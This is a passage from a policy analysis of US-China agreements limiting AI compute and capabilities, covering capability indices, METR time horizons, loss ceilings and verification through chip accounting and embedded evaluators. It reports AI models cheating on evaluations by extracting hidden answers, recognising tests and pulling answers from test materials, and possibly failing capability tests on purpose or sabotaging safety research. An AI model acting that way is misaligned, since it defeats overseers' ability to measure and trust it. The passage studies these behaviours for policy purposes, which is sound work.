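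If a single company with full control of its own policy didn't deliver the second half on schedule, two rival governments may well do worse. A plan to wait for a dangerous capability and then act could also fail, according to the AI Futures Project, because the government may change its mind or because more dangerous capabilities may arrive before everyone agrees that the first one has. Countries that signed a conditional rule because they never expected it to take effect will also have reason to dispute that its condition has been met.

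Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, makes the best case for starting anyway. A mature science of AI risk could easily take decades to develop, so Karnofsky suggests that companies treat their first commitments like an early software product, putting a rough version into use, noticing what goes wrong and continuing to revise it. Critics should then worry less about how rigorous the first version is and more about whether the company revises it often, lists the open questions and eventually resolves them.

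Amodei's plan includes a useful form of staging, though it does not require the steps to happen strictly in order. In his September essay, he treats embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any later commitment, and cites the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Evaluators who have already spent a year inside a company would know which capability tests work and how the company uses its compute, and an agreement on either limit could draw on that knowledge.

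Karnofsky's reply works better for companies than for treaties. A company can amend its policy in a week, but it can also loosen it, and Anthropic's 2024 revision was the kind of iteration Karnofsky recommends. The European Commission can change the Act's compute threshold without a new law, but under MIRI's draft treaty either the United States or China could block a lasting change. Governments restricted nuclear tests in steps, which shows that later treaties can go further than earlier ones, but even a first agreement that countries readily sign may be hard to amend.

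Negotiators could discourage inaction by writing a default into the first agreement. For example, if the parties had not agreed on a capability standard within two years, the compute trigger could become a cap. That would put pressure mainly on the United States, which would lose the use of more chips, and China might stall until the cap took effect. Letting the agreement expire instead would put pressure on whichever government valued the first stage more.

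## Whether a limit can be drawn on capabilities that improve by degrees

A deadline for agreeing on a capability standard is useful only if governments can define that standard. Arms control negotiators could count warheads, and two inspectors looking into the same silo would report the same number, but capabilities have no natural unit. A model can be strong at one task and weak at a similar one, and its abilities usually improve gradually, with no obvious point at which to set a limit.

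### Scores without a unit

The Epoch Capabilities Index is probably the best candidate for a common scale. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of public notes on an Anthropic model card, it relies on item response theory, which examiners also use to compare students who took different tests. Each model has an ability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness α, and the method assumes that

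expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Statisticians look for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known results.

Only the difference between C and D matters in this formula, so adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would not change the result. Someone has to choose the zero point and the size of a step. Epoch AI's published table sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. One point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between them.

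*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmark scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not how much better. A small rise in the score might mean a large improvement or hardly any. A ranking is almost enough to write a cap, since a treaty could forbid models stronger than GPT-5. But governments also have to bargain over where to set the cap, and a government asked to accept a maximum score of 150 instead of 155 can't tell how much capability it would be giving up.

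A single benchmark has a more familiar unit, the percentage of questions answered correctly, but models soon reach the top of the scale. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4%, GPT-4o 88.7% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. A treaty that capped MMLU scores at 90% would have allowed GPT-4o and banned GPT-4.1, although the difference between their scores hardly matters for security. A cap at 95% would never have banned any model.

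AI abilities also vary within a narrow field such as AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. A limit on models that can "do AI research" would have to specify which of these tasks count, and whether strength in one makes up for weakness in another.

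### Smooth progress and sudden abilities

Steady progress on an index can come with a sudden gain on a particular task. Suppose a task has many steps and fails if any step fails. If the steps are independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of finishing the task is the chance of completing one step raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Reliability on each step | Chance of finishing 10 steps | Chance of finishing 50 steps |
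|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | Almost none |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

A tester who tracked reliability per step would see gradual improvement throughout, but one who recorded only finished 50-step tasks would see almost no improvement until quite late, followed by a sudden jump.

Scoring methods can also hide steady progress. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, examined five families of small models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On one science benchmark, the probability a model assigned to the correct answer, out of everything it could write, rose closely with training compute for about 90% of the questions. The share fell to 40% when they compared the correct answer only with the wrong answers offered, as a multiple-choice test does. A model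 gets a question right only if it assigns the correct answer a higher probability than each wrong answer offered, and the probabilities of those wrong answers fluctuate as models grow.

Schaeffer and colleagues note that earlier work traced some apparent leaps to the researchers' choice of metric. This finding helps more with forecasting than with security. For a network's owner, the leap in the last column is real, because an intruder who completes 49 of 50 steps has not broken in.

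A ceiling on a capability index is arbitrary, but everyone can watch a developer approach it, and exceeding it by one point does little harm, so the penalty can be mild. A ban on a particular ability is easier to justify to the public, but a developer may unintentionally produce a model with that ability when the previous model lacked it. OpenAI's sudden run of mathematical results came about this way. Such a ban needs either early warning from simpler skills or a wide safety margin.

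### Kaplan's objections to a loss ceiling

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gives the best evidence so far of how much depends on the choice of scale. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was answering Pachocki's proposal for common limits based partly on pretraining loss. He compared loss with scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which draws mostly on internal benchmarks. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports his figures for four OpenAI models:

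| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Lower loss is better, so a limit on loss would be a minimum. A minimum of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279 but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5. The differences in score come largely from reinforcement learning, whose effect loss does not measure.

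Epoch AI's public index gives the same ranking as the index built mainly on Anthropic's private tests, which is not neutral evidence. Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 between 131.4 and 139.3 and o3 between 143.9 and 148.9, so the ranges do not overlap. A possible problem with OpenAI's loss figures matters little here, because all four models in the table came with or after the change that raised it. thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, which could distort the curve.

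Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily manipulate loss. A company near the cap could change how it ends a training run, add a second training objective, or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. Each would make the loss look worse without making the finished model weaker. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the company would lose almost nothing. To look weaker on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie. This argument is weaker for models that a company uses only internally, because they have no customers. Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 in November, against 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, its best public one.

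His third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies toward heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores. In automated audits of four recent Claude models, the misalignment score, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. This is thin evidence, because there are only four models and Kaplan concedes that the largest was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. Anthropic was also planning to pretrain a new model in January, so it had an interest in showing that larger pretrained models are safer.

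Kaplan would still use loss, but only as an early warning. As IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* and 机器之心 describe his proposal, developers would combine it with:

- capability scores such as the Epoch index, taken after post-training;
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring;
- measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how far people remain involved.

The plan would also include embedded evaluators and a waiting period, as Amodei's does.

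This makes sense for a company or a regulator that can weigh several signs at once. It is less suited to a treaty, because Kaplan sets no level for any of the measures and no rule for when they conflict, as they do now. METR calculated on November 24 that OpenAI's loss had fallen roughly four to ten times faster since early 2026 than before, while the Epoch index had not sped up nearly as much. Negotiators couldn't expect a limit on one measure to stay accurate when converted into a limit on the other.

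A single loss figure couldn't be set for every company either, because, as Pachocki conceded, results are hard to compare between companies. Claude Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra's of 0.761 don't mean that Anthropic's model is three times better at predicting text. Kaplan notes that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

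Compute has a similar weakness, though it is much easier to count. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, but Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than that to train, often far less. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that amount in any single run, but it would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Since June, Anthropic has been asking lawmakers to lower such thresholds to 10²⁵ FLOP.

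### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

METR's time horizon measures ability in a real unit, hours. METR has people and models attempt the same tasks and rates each task by how long it takes a person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. On METR's original chart, the horizon doubled about every four months.

The method started to fail when models became able to do nearly all of the tasks. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long. The top of the interval is about 6.5 times the bottom, or 2.7 doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is almost 11 months of progress, from about four months behind the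 16-hour estimate to about seven months ahead of it.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR has only estimated how long people would need for the longest tasks, so the unit of measurement is becoming less certain. In one open-ended task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Progress is still exponential on tasks that a computer can check, but models are weaker where success depends on judgment.

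The open-ended tasks are the most relevant to a limit on AI research, because choosing what to study takes judgment. They also need human graders, and American and Chinese graders might well disagree about whether a research plan was good.

Critics had complained before the update that the original test was imprecise. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* notes that the test's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, though the models came out 15 months apart and the newer one is plainly better. The test shows the trend over several years but is less suited to enforcing a cap, which requires a judgment about one model.

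A cap also requires evidence that a model is *not* too capable. If a model passes every test, testers learn only that its ability is at least as high as the tests can measure. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* observes that companies defend their releases partly with evidence that puts an upper limit on risk, and that the tests able to provide this evidence are running out. It mentions one remedy, testing models on unsolved problems. These don't run out as quickly, but a model's failure to solve one is little evidence of whether it could attack a power grid.

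### A ceiling at 155

Suppose the United States and China had agreed in late 2025 to allow no model above 155 on the Epoch index. Epoch AI scored Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. From these figures, Google could correctly say that its score was under the limit, and the Chinese government could correctly reply that the model might be three points over it.

The parties could settle this by assigning the burden of proof. If a developer must prove that it complies, its model's whole interval has to be below 155. Gemini 3 Pro's interval reaches 4.4 points above its score, so a model with the same uncertainty could score at most 150.6. If the accuser must prove a violation, the whole interval has to be above 155, which would require a score of at least about 157.5. Between 150.6 and 157.5, neither side could prove its claim.

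The index rose 20 points in the nearly 14 months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, or about 1.5 points a month. At that rate, the 4.4-point safety margin sets a developer back three months. The margin would have ruled out Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, all of which scored below 155. The best model to pass would have been GPT-5 Pro, at 150.3. The leading Chinese models scored about 145, so in 2025 the margin would have held back only American companies.

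The burden of proof also affects how willingly developers submit to testing. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3, with an interval from 139.5 to 152.5. If developers must prove compliance, more testing helps them because it narrows the interval and lets their models score closer to the limit. If the accuser must prove a violation, developers benefit from keeping the interval wide.

The margin between a model's true ability and the capability ceiling matters more in a package. In the worked example of two limits that share one penalty, the capability limit held only while false alarms stayed below about 1.5% per period. Suppose measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 points, an invented figure. An honest developer's model with a true ability of 153 would then score above the ceiling of 155 in 16% of tests. To bring false alarms down to 1.5%, the developer would have to keep the model's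 true ability 4.3 points below the ceiling. A separate capability agreement could tolerate a smaller margin, because an error would not endanger the compute limit.

### Limits that could still work

A total ban on improving frontier models would not require a capability score, but exceptions to it are hard to define. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) note that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. They propose a narrower definition so that companies can still do safety research and serve outside customers, and they accept that its boundaries will be fuzzy. When in doubt, they would count work as capabilities work even if it might be harmless, which errs on the side of caution as a safety margin on a capability index does.

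This is the easiest capability limit to put in a package. Inspectors would enforce it largely by watching chips, so the compute rules would be part of it anyway, and the parties would not need a long negotiation over test scores. But governments would also give up the most by accepting this limit, and those that reject it would lose the compute limit too if the two were bundled.

*Wide bands* make measurement errors matter less. A treaty could require developers to declare models between 130 and 150 on the index, submit those between 150 and 170 to outside testing, and seek approval for anything higher. With a disputed zone of seven points around each boundary, about a third of the scale would still be open to argument. But the argument would usually be about an extra round of testing, which a developer can accept without admitting that it broke the treaty. The drawback is that capabilities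 can improve a lot within one band, since a 20-point band covers the entire distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

Capability bands probably belong in their own agreement. As models reach the top of the old benchmarks, statisticians will have to add new ones and recalculate everyone's scores, and a technical body would have to move the boundaries between bands. If the same agreement also limited compute, either government could use each adjustment to renegotiate the compute limits.

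Limits on *named tasks* don't require a general scale of capability. For example, the parties might agree to keep models from helping untrained people make a biological weapon. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how testers could check this with a threat simulation. Novices attempt a stand-in for the main steps, some with a model and some without, and testers compare the groups' success rates.

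Even here someone must decide how much help is too much, and small trials give imprecise results. In an invented example, if 24% of 50 novices succeeded with the model and 10% of another 50 succeeded without it, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about zero to 28 percentage points. The list of tasks would also miss any danger that nobody had thought of.

Limits on named tasks are the best candidates for separate agreements. Both governments have their own reasons to keep biological weapons away from terrorists, so neither needs a concession on compute in return for limiting AI's ability to help make them. They could also sign one agreement for each task, so that a dispute over hacking tests would not hold up the rule on biology.

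*Limits on the rate of change* suit those who want to slow AI down without naming a stopping point. But a rate is harder to measure than a level because it combines the errors in two scores. If each score has a standard deviation of 2 points and the errors are independent, a true gain of 9 points over six months could be measured as anything from 3 to 15. Measuring over two years would be more accurate but far too slow to stop a sudden acceleration.

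Two good measures can also disagree about when progress sped up. Epoch AI found that growth in the best index score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, while METR's time horizon accelerated by 40% that October. METR estimates that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. With an interval that wide, nobody could say with confidence whether Anthropic had broken a limit of 1.5 times the earlier rate. The estimate also depends on access to unreleased models, which raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so a foreign government could not check the conclusion.

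Negotiators could instead limit what drives the rate of improvement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Compute allocation is the easiest of these to turn into a rule, as in the AI Futures Project's plan for compute shares, so a rate limit would pair naturally with a compute limit. Like equal compute shares, an equal rate limit would preserve the American lead, so China might accept one only in a package that gave it something else.

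## Whether compliance with each limit can be checked

Whatever the United States and China agree to, each will want proof that the other is complying. Companies want such proof too. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said in June that it would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Inspectors would have to do quite different work to check each of the two limits.

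| | Compute limit | Capability limit |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors must see | Chips, and records of what the chips did | The model, including versions the developer has not released |
| When | From the day a chip leaves the factory | During and after training, and again whenever the developer changes the model |
| What the developer reveals | The size and location of its data centers and, for closer checks, some of its code | Access to the model and, for closer checks, its methods and internal research |
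| Most likely error | Missing chips that nobody declared | Underestimating the model, or disagreeing about how to score it |

### Counting chips and accounting for their time

According to Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors checking a compute limit first have to find the chips and then show that nobody is using them for a forbidden training run.

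Inspectors could start checking declared chips immediately and with little technology, by visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure they stay there. Future chips could report their own location by exchanging messages with servers around the world, since the response times show roughly how far away a chip is. That would spare governments some visits, but each chip would need better security to protect a secret key from tampering. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centers, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across many sites.

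A data center would keep a register of the work its chips did. Inspectors would verify as many entries as they could, and the owner would then have to show that the unverified chip-hours were too few for a violation. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting.

The difficulty depends heavily on the cap. Take an invented data center with 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, it can perform

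10,000 × (7.8 × 10⁶) × (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Inspectors would have to account for 68% of the chips' time to rule out a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and 97% to rule out one of 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap in MIRI's draft treaty. The 97% would rise to 99.7% if a country had ten such data centers and could train one model across all of them.

Scher and Thiergart describe several ways to verify the entries:

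- *Running some of the work again.* Inspectors repeat a sample of the declared jobs and compare the results. If they choose 2% of jobs at random and a violation requires 150 false entries, they have a 95% chance of picking at least one. But the developer has to hand over its code, so both governments would need a data center that they trust not to leak it. Scher and Thiergart call that "a tall order".
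- *Reading outside signals.* Power consumption gives some indication of what chips are doing without exposing any code. A government determined to cheat could probably defeat this check, although temporary access to code would make it more reliable.
- *Limiting connections.* Inspectors could let 128 chips, for example, exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with other chips. The group could still answer customers' questions, because text takes up little data, but it couldn't efficiently take part in a large training run. This requires physical access but no code.
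- *Attaching a secure processor.* A tamper-resistant device could record what is in a chip's memory so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

Most of these methods needed years of development when Scher and Thiergart wrote, but the two argue that physical access can often replace missing technology. A government that wants a treaty soon would therefore have to let foreign inspectors into its data centers.

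Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors who remain unsure can also have the hardware switched off and keep checking that it stays off. The owner loses money, but the parties don't have to agree on whether anyone cheated.

That remedy works only for chips inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping misuse in monitored facilities, making sure new chips go to such facilities, and finding existing chips outside them. As the compute needed for a violation shrinks, the third task becomes infeasible first, because small facilities look more like ordinary buildings and there are more buildings to check. The other two tasks remain more feasible because inspectors can shut down a known facility and few factories make advanced chips.

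Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI, which used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Epoch AI also identified the facilities that house 15% of the total, though it looked only for large ones. Governments with inspectors and intelligence services could trace and locate many more chips. If they tracked every new chip, they would have to search for undeclared ones only once, when the agreement began.

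In testimony to the Canadian Parliament, published by openparliament.ca, AI researcher David Krueger said the most robust approach would be to stop making AI chips altogether, because technical verification is more complicated and less reliable. A production halt would avoid much of the verification work, but it would not affect the millions of chips that companies already own.

### What a capability test can establish

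To check a cap on capabilities, inspectors need proof that a model lacks an ability, and a failed test can't provide it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks.

Inspectors also have to agree on what counts as success. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of its time horizon depends almost entirely on how one scores these attempts:

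| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR can measure reliably |

A treaty with a hypothetical cap of 24 hours would allow or forbid this model depending on which row the parties used. They could agree in advance to count cheating as failure, as METR usually does, but then a model that cheated more would appear less capable, and its developer would have less reason to stop the cheating.

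METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still judged, from the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. That evidence may be good enough for a company deciding whether to release a model, but a rival government would have to trust scores supplied by the company it was trying to check.

A test result also applies only to the version that inspectors tested. More post-training, better tools or more time to work can make the model more capable afterwards. Any certificate would have to expire when the developer resumed training, and inspectors would need a way to find out when that happened.

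As a partial solution, Scher and Thiergart suggest using a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both parties have approved and doesn't reveal either party's sensitive data to the other. Inspectors could use it to confirm that a company was deploying the same model they had tested. But existing chips may not withstand an attack by a government, and even a secure test reveals little if its questions are poor.

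Models can often recognize tests, too. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes the system card that Anthropic published about the model. The model mentioned less often than its predecessor that it might be in a test, but further analysis found that it could often tell tests from real use without saying so. Counting such remarks therefore underestimates how often models recognize tests. Ivanov notes in a short forum post that Apollo Research cited the model's awareness of being tested as a reason Apollo could not evaluate it properly.

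Recognizing a test can also raise a model's score. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on 1,266 problems from BrowseComp, a test of finding information online. In two runs the model figured out which test it was taking and got the answers from the test's materials, according to pkm-wiki's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*.

A model's ability to recognize tests matters most when the test is of how the model chooses to behave. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants in an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research, and examined whether the models could tell the test from real use. A model that recognizes such a test might behave well only during the test. To weaken a capability test, it would have to fail on purpose. The evidence from Claude Opus 4.6 shows that a model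 could know when to do this, but doesn't show that it does. A government that wanted its models to be judged within a capability limit would have an obvious reason to encourage deliberate failure.

Outside testers also get little time. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release and tested it on five tasks. METR said it wasn't checking compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies, whereas a treaty inspector would have to check compliance with the treaty's limit.

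### What METR learned inside Anthropic

Evaluators learn much more when a company opens its records. From August to October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to thezvi, the team interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, the history of improvements in training efficiency, and staff surveys. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR still did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

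METR's access made a large difference. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of the models METR considered had finished training between July and October but remained unreleased. Inspectors who tested only public models would have missed them. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain why Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, so inspectors who tracked only training compute would have missed the acceleration. METR's view of what might slow further progress changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail, which suggests a shallower inspection could have reached a different conclusion.

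Evaluators with private information could also check the company's public statements. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. In the public version of its next report, in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two in the private version and wrote that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's judgment that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

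In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR could not determine whether Anthropic had crossed its own early-warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. If evaluators with METR's level of access and a cooperative company could not settle the question, a joint American and Chinese body probably could not either.

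Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's full report of about 100 pages, so the public saw much less than METR did. Under their agreement, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the material was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

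His second reason applies even more strongly between rival states. Chinese companies could learn how to speed up their own work from the records that would convince China that Anthropic had slowed down. Counting chips exposes much less, because a rival learns how much hardware a company has but not how it trains its models. Compute inspections carry the same risk only when inspectors ask to read or rerun code.

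### What embedded evaluators can add

The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan would have such access permanently. They could follow a model from its first training run, notice when the company changed it after a test, and compare what managers tell the public with what employees say internally. METR has already made shorter visits, placing one employee at Anthropic for three weeks and later sending one to OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. Both times, the visitors found previously unknown weaknesses in the company's systems for monitoring its own AI agents.

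This could work well within one country. If Congress doubted an evaluator's public summary, it could demand the underlying evidence, and thezvi supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. The Chinese government has no such power over an American company, and would have little reason to trust an evaluator that the company had invited and whose report the company could edit. Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR needed the company's approval to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but warns that the public shouldn't treat the arrangement as robust formal oversight.

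If each government instead sent its own evaluators into the other's companies, the evaluators would see the evidence themselves, but also the trade secrets that Anthropic redacted. A joint body or evaluators from a third country could report only whether a company had kept to the limit, but then each government would have to accept a conclusion it couldn't check. Spies would also target these evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents this year, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes no sensitive information leaked.

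Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both governments could one day run the tests and reveal only the result. This would require considerable progress in AI, and governments that distrust each other's models may find it hard to agree on which one to use.

An embedded evaluator also cannot see a project that the host government never declared. To find such projects, governments would have to rely on chip tracking, intelligence and whistleblowers, whichever limit they had agreed on.

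### Whether anyone can check a limit on research

MIRI's draft treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, so inspectors would have a third thing to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms for checking such restrictions, some of which are not ready to use.

The main difficulty is that many new ideas take very little compute to develop. A study cited by Scher found that researchers developed about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, or around 10²¹ FLOP. Under MIRI's draft, oversight of training runs would begin at ten times that amount. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

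However, an idea that works in a small experiment may fail in a large model. Researchers need more compute to test it at that scale, which makes them easier to detect. They also need rare skills. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people could advance frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them.

Some of the mechanisms have precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member country, and that country has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one, so this precedent is weak evidence that governments would use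 a similar right for AI.

Scher also suggests that an AI system could read a company's code and report only possible violations, which would protect other secrets. Inspectors would have to make sure that the company submitted all of its code and that nobody could fool the system.

Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. The estimate applies more to people who obey the law than to a secret government program. It could also become outdated as AI systems take over research, because a government can copy an AI researcher far more easily than it can recruit a human one. But people would object less to constant monitoring of AI systems than of human scientists.

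Several of Scher's mechanisms depend on inspections for the other two limits. For example, inspectors who test a finished model could notice that it is more capable than its training compute would explain. This would not prove that anyone had done forbidden research, but it would give inspectors a reason to look for it.

### Shared inspections and separate penalties

Because inspectors can check a compute limit more reliably than a capability limit, a penalty that applies to both is risky. Inspectors can usually settle a dispute over a chip count by counting again, but a dispute over capabilities may depend on how to score cheating, or on evidence that one side refuses to show. If a capabilities dispute suspended a joint agreement, inspectors could lose access to the data centers just when each government most suspected the other of cheating. Under separate agreements, they could keep monitoring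 the chips while the governments argued about the model.

Shared inspections are the best reason to negotiate the two limits together. Compute records can show that a company resumed training after a test, or that it completed a large run and never submitted the model for testing. In the example of pooled penalties, inspectors caught 30% of violations of the capability limit. If compute records helped them catch more than half, and false alarms were rare, the capability limit would hold without a shared penalty.

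For that to happen, the governments would have to agree on access that serves both limits, because a right to enter a data center and count its chips doesn't include a right to test the model trained on them. Negotiators could put the shared access rules in an inspection protocol and still keep the limits in separate treaties, each with its own penalties and exit clause.

The protocol would have to cover more than chips, because the acceleration at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in training compute. Inspectors would need at least the dates of training runs and access to the resulting models, and perhaps some of the code. Requiring more of this would put more trade secrets at risk, and governments that would have accepted cameras and a chip count might refuse to sign.

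## What happens when only one of the two is limited

Governments that refuse such wide inspections may end up with only one of the two limits, and developers would make progress in whatever way the agreement leaves unrestricted. Under a compute cap, they could shift their effort to finding methods that get more out of each operation (displacement). Under a cap on capability or loss, they could keep improving their methods and buying chips without using either to build a stronger model. This would create an overhang of stored progress that they could use quickly once the cap ended. Displacement and overhang are the main practical argument against negotiating the limits separately.

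### How quickly a compute cap loses its force

The effect of better methods on a fixed cap follows from one line of arithmetic:

compute a run can match = cap × (yearly gain in efficiency)^years

If training methods become three times as efficient each year, as MIRI's drafters assumed, then after three years a run at their 10²⁴ FLOP cap can match one that would have needed 10²⁴ × 3³ = 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start.

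The true rate may well be higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an early 2026 review of the published estimates, gives a best guess of 10 times a year including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a 10²⁴ FLOP run matches after three years | Time until it matches 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of Llama 3.1 405B's run | Pace of progress compared with no cap |
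|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 8 × 10²⁴ | 5.2 years | 30% |
| 3× | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 years | 41% |
| 10× | 10²⁷ | 1.6 years | 59% |
| 50× | 1.3 × 10²⁹ | 11 months | 71% |

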